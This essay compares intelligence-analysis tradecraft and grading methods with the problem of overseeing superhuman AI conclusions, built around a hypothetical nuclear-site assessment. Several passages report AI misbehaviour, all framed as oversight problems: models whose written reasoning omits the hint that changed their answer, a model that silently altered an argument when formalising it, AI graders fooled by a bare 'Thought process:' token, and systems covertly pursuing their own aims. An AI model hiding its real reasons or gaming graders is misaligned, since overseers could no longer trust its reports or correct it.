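# What intelligence analysis teaches about judging AI conclusions that people cannot verify

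## The problem of judging a claim before the truth is known

Intelligence analysis is the work of telling a government what is probably true about matters that other people are hiding or have not yet decided. Analysts produce judgments, which are conclusions that go beyond the available evidence, such as a forecast of a coup or an explanation of why a factory has bought a certain alloy. The officials who receive a judgment usually have to act before anyone learns the ground truth, the facts that would show whether the judgment was right. Intelligence agencies have therefore developed ways of examining a judgment without knowing the answer. They grade sources, compare rival explanations, define what words like "likely" may mean, and score the accuracy of past judgments where possible.

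People who supervise advanced AI systems now face a similar difficulty. Here, a superhuman AI is a system whose judgments in at least one field are better than those of the people who review them. A government could come to depend on such a system for one narrow kind of question and have nobody on staff who could redo its work. Whether the agencies' methods would help depends on how well they have worked with human analysts and how closely an AI system resembles a human analyst.

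### From raw report to policymaker

Suppose an engineer abroad tells an officer of the CIA, the main US agency for human sources, that his firm has delivered vacuum pumps to an unmarked building in the hills. The officer writes down what the engineer said and how he learned it. A reports officer with access to the engineer's file compares the account with his earlier ones, considers whether someone in his job could have seen the delivery, removes his name, and sends out a few paragraphs with a short description of the source. This raw report contains no conclusion about what the building is for.

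An analyst who follows the country's nuclear programme reads the report alongside satellite photographs, intercepted messages and trade records, and drafts an assessment that the building probably houses centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Colleagues who know about centrifuges or the country's politics comment on the draft. The analyst's supervisor questions the argument and the wording, and other agencies with a stake in the subject propose changes or object. If the question is important enough for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint written judgment of the US agencies, a senior officer of the National Intelligence Council manages the drafting, representatives of the agencies go through the text together, and the heads of the agencies approve it. A briefer may then take a page of it to the president, who asks questions, sends some of them back to the analysts, and makes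 a decision.

Nobody in this chain has been inside the building. The reports officer knows the engineer but may know little about centrifuges, while the analyst understands centrifuges but usually doesn't know the engineer's name. The president reads a single page. Each of them examines the part of the work they can, and the working methods and written standards they use are called tradecraft.

### Why the truth is often missing

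Sometimes the truth emerges only long after a decision has been made. In October 2002, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Two years later, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported that it had found no stockpiles. In other cases, the truth remains unknown. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, like that of a nuclear explosion. A White House panel of scientists thought it was probably something else, many government analysts thought it was a bomb, and no state has ever admitted to a test. Acting on a judgment can also make it harder to check. If a government reinforces its border after a warning of attack and no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have deterred the attacker.

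Analysts distinguish secrets from mysteries, terms that Joseph Nye, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in the 1990s, helped to spread. A secret is a fact that somebody knows, such as the number of centrifuges in a hall, and a well-placed spy or a good enough sensor could reveal it. A mystery is an outcome not yet settled, such as whether the country's leader will order a bomb three years from now, which even the leader may not know. Since no source has the answer to a mystery, an honest analyst can offer only a probability, and a reviewer who insists on proof is asking for something that does not exist. Asking for proof of a secret is reasonable, though analysts often cannot get it.

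### Reviewers who cannot reproduce the work

Mathematics provides a public and unusually favourable example of the AI version of this problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. An internal model had produced most of the work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Human readers need far longer. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his specialty and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

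Formal verification here means a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The Economist counted 127 papers, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), a figure hard to reconcile with 42%.

The difference between the two groups is very large for a reviewer. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never ruled them out. The paper runs to 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the theorem takes nine lines. A reviewer who trusts Lean can skip the 199 pages and check whether the nine lines state the theorem that the paper announces. A person still has to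 do this check, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the collection match the original problems.

Without a Lean proof, reviewers have to check a result by reading the argument. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It revised fourteen more. The withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Accounts differ on who caught the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. In the Infobae article, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects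 most of the results to turn out correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An error in one result can also undermine others that depend on it. A claimed answer to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, a famous question about equations with fractional solutions, depends on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues described it. An intelligence assessment that relies on earlier assessments has the same weakness.

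Even a machine-checked proof can be valid when the argument it was meant to translate is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it would have taken the original argument to be sound.

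Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the Lean code needs five, which gives a weaker result. They do not say that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The theorem may therefore be correct even though the explanation that people read remains unchecked.

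Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also believed the Navier–Stokes result, but said they had learned very little from its 166 pages. Mathematicians can wait a while to understand a proof, but an official who must decide whether to act on a judgment needs the reasons for it more, because they show what new fact would overturn it.

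### Tasks on which approval is weak evidence

Most of the questions that governments ask have answers that cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a body of research implies. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success that experts agree on, and fuzzy tasks lack them. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, anyone can say whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to define one. But on hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the work is right.

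Bowkis and colleagues use the historical example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct their mistake because new experiments kept arriving. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the decision to deploy a powerful new AI system, where the decisive experiment would be the disaster itself. Developers need to estimate the probability that the system is not covertly pursuing its own aims, and they have to base the estimate on many studies that share methods and assumptions. Their estimate would resemble a National Intelligence Estimate, since both give a joint probability, based on overlapping evidence, about something that nobody can observe in time.

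Scalable oversight refers to methods that people or weaker systems can use to supervise a more capable AI system. One method breaks a hard question into parts that a person can judge. In another, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough, because none has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. They also argue that AI errors may be harder for reviewers to catch than human errors.

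Few sources directly compare this problem with supervising human experts, and those that do offer more analogy than evidence. In a short blog post, *Supervising unreliable experts*, yondonfu points out that organizations have long managed people who know more than their managers do. They use reporting lines, peer review, red teams (colleagues assigned to attack a plan) and retrospectives, and managers learn enough about the subject along the way to ask better questions. The point about learning is a good one, but a retrospective needs a known outcome, and companies get one far more often than intelligence agencies do.

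*Intelligence Community Failures*, an unsigned web page from Delegation Risk Framework, likens several intelligence agencies assessing one question to several AI systems checking one output. It argues that both arrangements fail when the supposedly independent judges share assumptions or unknowingly rely on one source. It claims that sixteen agencies amounted to one or two independent sources on Iraq, but does not explain how it reached that number. It also overstates the agreement, since the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in 2002 from the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The page warns that confident consensus often goes with error, but it bases this on a list of failures, which cannot show how often confident consensus was right. Its advice to trace whether several sources are really one is sound even without the numbers.

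### The State X case

In a hypothetical case, an AI system gives a government a 90% probability that State X has a covert uranium enrichment plant at a named site. Before the system's report, the probability was 20%. No one can inspect the site for two years.

The plant, if there is one, is a secret, not a mystery, because the people who built it know about it. But the government has to choose now between sanctions, talks, sabotage and waiting, and its choice may affect what inspectors eventually see. For example, State X could empty the hall after a public accusation.

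The questions officials should ask depend on the role the system played. It acts as a source if it supplies a fact that no person has seen, such as an order for centrifuge parts that it found among two million intercepted messages. Officials should then ask, as a reports officer would about the engineer, whether it could have had access to this information and whether it reports truthfully. The system acts as an analyst if officials have the same photographs and trade records and it supplies the step from that evidence to 90%. They can examine the reasoning, look for rival explanations and ask how earlier judgments of this kind turned out. The system acts as a reviewer if it examines a draft by a person or another AI. Officials then need to know whether it would notice the author's mistakes or make the same ones.

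The episode in mathematics shows how much a reviewer's output can vary in value. When Bastounis and colleagues put their concern about the Navier–Stokes lemma to GPT-6 Astra, the model gave page and line numbers for the discrepancy, which a person could check. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking a different OpenAI model about the new results. It dismissed at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". On its own, such a verdict also needs review. A single system may also fill several roles. The State X system could find the intercept, interpret it and then confirm its own draft, and a government would be wrong to treat these as three separate assurances, because they all come from one system.

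Even the eventual inspection will provide little evidence about whether 90% was the right probability. Finding a plant would be consistent with it, but so would finding an empty hall, because claims given a 90% probability should prove false one time in ten. Researchers therefore assess probabilities over many judgments, using several measures. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not. Coherence is whether a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability, regardless of accuracy. For example, a system that gives 90% to the plant and 30% to its absence is incoherent because the two must add up to 100%. Inter-analyst reliability is the degree to which different analysts give the same answer to the same question.

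While the site is still closed, the government could test coherence by asking the system related questions, and reliability by asking other analysts the same question. Coherent or unanimous answers can still be wrong. To measure calibration and discrimination, the government would need the system's record on other questions whose answers are now known.

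## Choosing a standard: accuracy, tradecraft or value to a decision

A reviewer who grades the State X report first has to decide whether a good report is one whose conclusion proves true, one whose author followed sound methods, or one that helps officials make a decision. Intelligence agencies have used all three standards, but *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) argues that none is reliable. Riehle spent more than thirty years as a US counterintelligence analyst and draws most of his examples from American agencies.

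### Accuracy

Outsiders usually ask about accuracy. Sherman Kent, who directed the CIA office that wrote National Intelligence Estimates in the 1950s, said that his "batting average" was one of the things people asked him about most often. Forecasting researchers also favour this standard and measure it with tools such as the Brier score.

To measure accuracy, reviewers compare old reports with later events. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for ministers, reviewed 36 of its papers on communist intentions. It counted 25 as proved correct, eight as not yet proved incorrect, and three, all about China, as wrong. The committee had also failed to foresee the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the North Korean attack of 1950, but a count of written judgments leaves out events that nobody wrote about. The reviewers admitted that they had left themselves a wide margin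 of error by wording some judgments loosely.

Kent's office tried something similar in 1955. Its reviewers sorted judgments into "on target", "off the mark" and "cannot tell", usually after six to twelve months. They never arrived at an overall success rate. Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, had once thought he could simply tick off the right and wrong judgments, but he wrote in 1969, "I tried it, and it proved to be impossible".

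Vague wording is still a problem. Riehle cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of a Canadian intelligence unit whose forecasts had only 5% false negatives and 7% false positives, but only 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to score. If reviewers leave out unclear forecasts, analysts can protect their record by writing vaguely about hard questions.

Accuracy can also mislead when a reviewer has only one or two results. Suppose one analyst examines the photographs and trade records of State X, considers whether the hall might be an ordinary pump factory, explains why this is less likely, and concludes that it is probably an enrichment plant. Inspectors find a pump factory. A second analyst, writing about another country, declares that a plant must exist because the country's leader is a liar, and inspectors find one. The second report is more accurate, although the analyst would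 have made the same argument if there had been no plant.

Over a longer record, the better analyst should be right more often. If the first analyst is right 80% of the time and the second 50%, and each answers one question unrelated to the other's, the first will be wrong while the second is right in 10% of cases (0.2 × 0.5). They will tie half the time. A reviewer therefore needs many questions to tell them apart, but has only one in the case of State X.

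### Value to a decision

Riehle regards influence on decisions as the most important standard, since governments pay for analysis to make better choices. It is also the hardest to measure. From 1955 the CIA compiled quarterly lists of estimates that had contributed to national security policy papers. Agencies now attach feedback forms to reports, survey officials every year, and have briefers note what the president and other readers ask. Few readers return the forms, and those who do tend to be very pleased or very annoyed. Even a close match between a report and a decision is weak evidence that the report influenced the decision. Riehle once wrote a report for a customer who carried out an operation in line with it a few days later, but Riehle never learned whether the report had played any part.

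An accurate report may have little influence. In October 1990 a US estimate forecast that Yugoslavia's federal system would collapse within a year and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the next June, and war followed. Riehle thinks the estimate would also have scored well on most of today's tradecraft standards. Yet it had little effect on policy, and Gregory Treverton and Renanah Miles studied the reasons in 2015. Officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia, and the estimate gave them no course of action because it concluded that the United States could not hold the country together.

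Conversely, officials may value a report because it agrees with them, and analysts who know this may change what they write. In The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* (2026), two former officials and a current one say that some US analysts avoid assessments that conflict with the White House's views for fear of retaliation. Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب* relays a report in The Atlantic about an unpublished annual survey of CIA analysts. In the survey, more analysts than before said that political pressure was affecting objectivity, though most were still satisfied with their immediate managers. Where analysts feel such pressure, an official's satisfaction with a report may reflect agreement with its conclusions more than its quality.

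A government would have the same problem if it judged the State X system by how useful ministers found it. Ministers who already favoured sanctions might find a 90% probability very useful, whether or not there was a plant.

### Tradecraft and ICD 203

A reviewer can apply the tradecraft standard on the day a report arrives, without waiting for events or asking the customer. US agencies use the criteria in a directive, ICD 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007. ODNI coordinates the agencies and was created by a reform of analysis that Congress ordered in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate on Iraq. The current version of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and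 consistent with nine tradecraft standards. The table applies these nine to the State X report.

| Tradecraft standard | What a grader could look for in the State X report |
|---|---|
| 1. Describes the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Where the intercepted order for parts came from, and how the system picked it out |
| 2. Expresses and explains uncertainty | Why the probability is 90%, and what would change it |
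| 3. Separates information from assumptions and judgments | "The firm delivered pumps" kept apart from "the pumps are for centrifuges" |
| 4. Analyses alternatives | Whether the hall could be an ordinary factory |
| 5. Is relevant to the customer and addresses implications | What a plant would mean for sanctions or talks |
| 6. Argues clearly and logically | The main conclusion first, with evidence for and against it |
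| 7. Explains changes from earlier judgments | Why the probability rose from 20% |
| 8. Makes accurate judgments | A claim precise enough for inspectors to check later |
| 9. Uses visual information where appropriate | A labelled satellite photograph |

The directive also defines probability words numerically. "Very likely", for example, means 80% to 95%. Analysts must not put a level of confidence, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood, because confidence describes the basis for the judgment and likelihood describes the event.

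ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group grades a random sample of reports each year and sends its findings to Congress. Its graders use an unpublished Rating Scale, which van Gelder, a member of a University of Melbourne research project on intelligence analysis, described in a 2019 blog post. They score most standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) and add written comments. Two graders agree on the scores and a third checks them. For accuracy, the scale instead has the levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how a judgment is worded, not whether it is true. Riehle reports that the group normally leaves accuracy out of its grades because it is so hard to determine.

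Individual agencies also grade their own work. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, gives each sampled report to two analysts from a different division, who may know little about its subject. If they can grade reports well, the method would be very attractive for overseeing AI, because people reviewing a superhuman system would also be grading work on subjects they know little about.

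The directive also provides for an ombuds, a senior official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds handles complaints confidentially and may open an inquiry. The ombuds may not hold any other job within ODNI, which is a change from the arrangement that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes, in which the head of the grading group also served as ombuds. That official could have had to hear complaints about standards that his own staff applied.

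The standards have prominent supporters. In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that grades there had steadily improved. In *Benchmarking Best Practices*, a National Intelligence University paper, Bishop (2024) calls the standards necessary but insufficient for good analysis and thinks they have raised its minimum quality more than its maximum. Critics include Josh Kerbel, who fears that writing to a list discourages creative thinking, and Mark Lowenthal, a former CIA official, who doubts that following the standards will necessarily make analysis accurate. Higher grades don't settle the dispute, because analysts may only have learned to write reports that meet the criteria.

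Officials have also cited the standards in political disputes. In 2025 ODNI claimed that a draft of its report on global trends violated them to promote a political agenda. In February 2026 the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports, saying they lacked objectivity. A former reviewer of the president's daily intelligence briefing examined the three that the agency published and found no such fault, according to *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian. Either side could be right, but if experienced readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same text, a report's grade may depend heavily on who gives it.

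### Whether graders agree

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind the claim that ICD 203 improves analysis: that different people can apply its standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments.

They tested the first two with postgraduate students in London, using invented intelligence problems that could be solved from the material provided. In the first experiment, 41 students graded 27 reports after spending about half an hour with a version of the Rating Scale. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between graders. Researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor, up to 0.59 fair, up to 0.74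 good, and anything higher excellent. The students' figure was 0.29. Their scores also correlated at only 0.29 with ratings by members of the Melbourne project, whom the researchers treated as experts.

In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes grading a practice report in small groups. Agreement rose to 0.61 on the ten reports that had three graders, and the correlation with the expert ratings also rose to 0.61. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for agreement ran from below zero to 0.89, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The improvement also depended on how the researchers combined the scores. When they weighted evidence and reasoning more heavily than presentation, agreement was only 0.49.

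Van Gelder also discusses a later, larger experiment from the Melbourne project. Fifteen people graded the same 64 reports over four working days. All had completed or were studying for a research degree, mostly in the humanities, and had experience of marking essays. They trained for two hours, grading sample reports and discussing their differences until they seemed to share an understanding of the criteria. They then worked alone. The researchers calculated how reliable the total score would be with one grader or with the average of several.

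| Number of graders | Intraclass correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.268 to 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.196 to 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.416 to 0.800 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.846 to 0.936 |

A single grader was therefore unreliable even after training, and the researchers recommended using at least three. Dropping the criterion on visual information, on which graders agreed very little, raised the reliability of three graders to 0.759, almost as high as the 0.768 for six graders using the full list.

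Averaging helps because one grader's harshness tends to cancel out another's generosity. If a single grader has reliability r, the average of k graders should have reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided their errors are independent. With r = 0.366 and k = 15, this gives 0.90, very close to the result. But averaging cannot remove an error that all graders share. If neat headings impress all fifteen, they will agree closely and still overrate a badly reasoned report.

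The graders suspected something like this. In interviews afterwards, they complained that the criteria encouraged box-ticking and that a report could gain marks merely by putting its assumptions under a separate heading. They also felt that an author who made a mistake in explaining a probability could lose more marks than one who gave no explanation. The graders were students judging short, self-contained problems. Trained officials might do better, but real reports are harder to judge.

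So the evidence for consistent grading is fairly good for groups and poor for individuals. The evidence that the standards capture good reasoning is weaker, because the experts used as the benchmark belonged to the Melbourne project and had helped to test the platform that produced the reports. Marcoci and colleagues left for later work the question of whether better-reasoned reports are more accurate. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who call the agencies' reliance on the assumption that they are "a massive institutional bet".

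### When the author is an AI system

Judging conclusions by tradecraft is riskier for AI than for human analysts. Developers train language models partly by having people, or other models standing in for them, compare answers, and then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. A model trained this way may learn to write text that looks well reasoned, including the features that ICD 203 graders look for. A human analyst who writes a convincing section on alternatives has usually had to think about some, but a language model can produce one in seconds for almost any conclusion.

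The State X government could test how much a high grade means by asking the system to write a second report from the same evidence, arguing that there is no plant. Graders who do not know which report states the system's actual view would then score both. If both receive high scores, the grade provides almost no evidence about whether the plant exists.

Careful graders might still find the weaker argument, but this takes a lot of work. Van Gelder points out that to judge whether a report has dealt properly with the alternatives, a grader has to work out for herself what they are. Her task may be as hard as the author's. A reviewer of a superhuman AI may be unable to do it, and could then check only whether the report has a section on alternatives.

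Adding up the scores can also hide a serious fault. With eight standards worth up to 3 points each, a report with a disastrous error of logic could score 0 for argument and still receive 21 out of 24. Van Gelder discusses a rule that would prevent this, under which no report can be excellent overall unless its logic is excellent. He also suggests that graders could start from full marks and deduct points for specific faults. This would suit AI reports well, because an invented source or a contradiction is strong evidence against even a fluent report, while the absence of visible faults is much weaker evidence in its favour.

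Other AI systems could do the grading, and some already do so in other fields. OpenAI released a test called HealthBench in 2025, with grading criteria for 5,000 conversations about health that 262 physicians helped write. GPT-4.1 graded answers against these criteria, and its grades matched those of physicians about as well as physicians matched one another. But many of the criteria were specific, such as whether an answer included advice to seek emergency care, and the physicians knew enough medicine to write them. Nobody could write an equally specific list for State X without knowing what a correct assessment would contain.

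AI graders can also reward the appearance of reasoning. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had models check answers against a correct solution. The models often accepted a response that contained only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" or even a single colon. Fifteen copies of one model would not solve this, because they would tend to make the same mistake. The high reliability of fifteen human graders depended on their errors being at least partly independent.

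### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People sometimes invent reasons after reaching a conclusion, and AI systems can too. But graders who ask an analyst to show her reasoning usually assume that it led her to the conclusion. In a similar mismatch, the Lean proof that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Bastounis and colleagues did not follow the argument it was meant to translate.

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, sets out what an AI tool would need to do to meet the standards on separating facts from judgments and analysing alternatives. It should cite documents that an analyst can open, mark what it took directly from them, and keep facts apart from descriptions. For example, a surveillance report should record that a driver ran red lights before calling the driving "evasive". The tool should also explain why it rejected an alternative and revise its assumptions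 when new information contradicts them. McMahon also endorses a requirement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that an explanation correctly reflect how the system produced its output.

This last requirement is much harder to check than the others. An analyst can open a cited document and see whether it mentions the pumps, but she cannot tell from it whether the pumps had anything to do with the figure of 90%.

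In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models disclose what influences their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, about 39%. In most cases, therefore, a reader would have seen a plausible argument and missed what had changed the answer. Both models are now old, and these rates may not hold for current systems, but the result shows that a detailed explanation can leave out a decisive influence.

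An incomplete explanation may still contain a good argument. If the pumps, the photographs and the intercepted order make a plant very likely, that is true whatever happened inside the system, and an expert who can follow the argument can accept it. But reviewers of a superhuman AI may have to rely on its judgment for steps they cannot assess, and they then need to know what that judgment depends on. If the system settled on 90% because its instructions mentioned that a minister suspected a plant, its report would in effect repeat the minister's own suspicion to him as intelligence.

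The government can look for this by changing the inputs. It could remove the pump deliveries from the evidence and rerun the system several times, since answers may vary by chance. If the report calls the deliveries decisive but the probability stays at 90%, the explanation is probably wrong. The government could also change only the minister's stated opinion. If the probability then falls to 50%, officials should stop treating the original figure as an independent assessment, even if the report scored well.

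## Grading the source and the report

ICD 203 applies to finished assessments. Intelligence services also grade the raw reports that go into them, often with the Admiralty Code, which Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. B2, for example, means that the source is usually reliable and the report is probably true.

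### How the code works

The table summarises the version the US Army used in the 1970s. NATO has since changed some of the wording but kept the structure.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Likely to be true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
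| D | Usually unreliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | No way to judge whether it is true |

The person who assigns the grade is often not the analyst who later reads it. The reports officer would choose the letter for the engineer who reported the delivery of pumps based on the engineer's earlier reports. Under NATO's 2003 definitions, which Dragos posted in an online forum, an A source is "tried and trusted", while a B source has been successful in the past but leaves some doubt. E is the lowest grade and means the source has a bad record, while F means only that the source has no history.

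To choose the number, the officer compares the report with everything else known about the subject. A 1 requires confirmation from another source, a 5 is for a report that contradicts earlier information, and a 6 means there is nothing to compare it with. The officer should choose the letter and the number separately, so that trust in the source doesn't make an implausible claim look credible. If the engineer had always been right but now reported something that every satellite photograph contradicted, the grade could be A5. A stranger whose account fitted the photographs could get an F2.

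### Whether officers keep the two scales apart

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a 1968 study by Baker and colleagues of reports from a US Army field exercise. In 87% of the graded reports, the letter for the source matched the number for the report, as in A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74%. Grades do little to help an analyst tell reports apart when about three-quarters of them are the same.

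Matching grades can be reasonable, because reliable sources tend to send true reports. Samet points out that when an officer knows nothing else about a claim, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But the number then adds nothing to the letter, and an analyst who sees B2 may wrongly believe that somebody has compared the content with other evidence.

Lack of time may also have contributed. *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969) describes flow charts that led officers to a grade through yes-or-no questions. The charts made grading neither faster nor more accurate, and the researchers concluded that intelligence staff did not have time to use the scheme at all. Samet, in another account of this line of research, reports that officers on an intelligence course chose a different number from the school's answer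 about half the time.

Samet himself studied how people read the grades. He gave 37 Army captains, all near the end of an intelligence course, the same exercises twice, two weeks apart. In one, they had to imagine that a computer fault had deleted half of a grade and estimate what the missing half was. Ten captains treated the letter as no guide to the number, in line with the Army manual. The other 27 expected the two to match. In another exercise, the captains estimated the probability that an attack would happen if a report with a given grade predicted it. Their average answers were:

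| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| **2** | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| **3** | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| **4** | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| **5** | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

The number mattered more than the letter. A drop of one level in the number lowered the estimate about as much as a drop of two levels in the letter. When the captains had to pick between conflicting reports, such as an A3 and a C1, they chose the one with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

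The captains' answers varied widely around these averages. "Fairly reliable" meant a 40% chance of truth to one captain and 80% to another, and "possibly true" had the same range. The captains largely agreed on how the grades ranked, so the code seems to convey the order of reports much better than how likely each one is to be true.

*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts. Participants saw grades without any report attached and rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Unlike Samet's captains, they generally gave the letter and the number similar weight when judging accuracy, although the analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5.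 For trustworthiness, they relied more on the letter. Samet's captains had an imagined attack to think about, which may explain some of the difference.

The participants also rated the same grades twice, which let the researchers measure how consistent their answers were. An earlier study by Mandel and colleagues had found that people rated matched grades, such as A1, more consistently than conflicting ones, such as A5. Kelly and colleagues instead found the most consistent ratings for moderately mixed grades, such as A3. Much of this difference comes from how the two studies measured error. Matched grades often get ratings near 0 or 100, where the earlier measure tended to make errors look small and the new one counts them somewhat more heavily. When the researchers applied the new measure to the earlier data, the advantage of matched grades disappeared. They then compared C3, a matched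 grade in the middle of the scale, with the conflicting grades A5 and E1, and found a clear advantage for C3 over only one of them. It therefore remains unclear whether conflicting grades confuse readers.

Researchers disagree about what should replace the code. In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue that current methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity" and prefer flexible guidelines suited to the context. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) offers a formal procedure for sorting messages into descriptive categories. Samet wanted a single probability that the report is true, together with a separate, regularly updated record of each source. His proposal is the most useful for State X, because the government has to decide what to do with a number.

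### What a grade should do

A grade is useful if it lets a reader work out how much to change his mind. Suppose the government has the AI's past answers about many suspected nuclear sites, and inspectors have since established whether each site had a plant. The AI answered "yes" for 80% of the sites with a plant and 20% of the sites without one. Dividing 80% by 20% gives a likelihood ratio of 4, so a "yes" is four times as likely when there is a plant as when there isn't.

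Now imagine 100 sites like the one in State X, where the probability before the AI's report was 20%. Twenty have plants, and the AI answers "yes" for 16 of them (80% of 20). Eighty have no plant, and the AI answers "yes" for 16 of those too (20% of 80). Half of the 32 "yes" answers are right, so the probability of a plant in State X should rise to 50%, well short of the 90% that the AI states. Odds give the same result more quickly:

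odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio = (20/80) × 4 = 1, or 50%.

To reach 90%, the odds would have to move from 4 to 1 against a plant to 9 to 1 in favour, which takes a likelihood ratio of 36. If the AI still detected 80% of real plants, it could wrongly answer "yes" for only about 2% of sites without one. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the government would have to test the AI on about 135 sites without a plant and get no false alarms.

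Governments rarely have such a long record. If the 80% and 20% figures came from 20 sites with plants and 20 without, a standard 95% interval for the likelihood ratio would run from about 1.6 to 10. The probability of a plant could then be from 29% to 71%.

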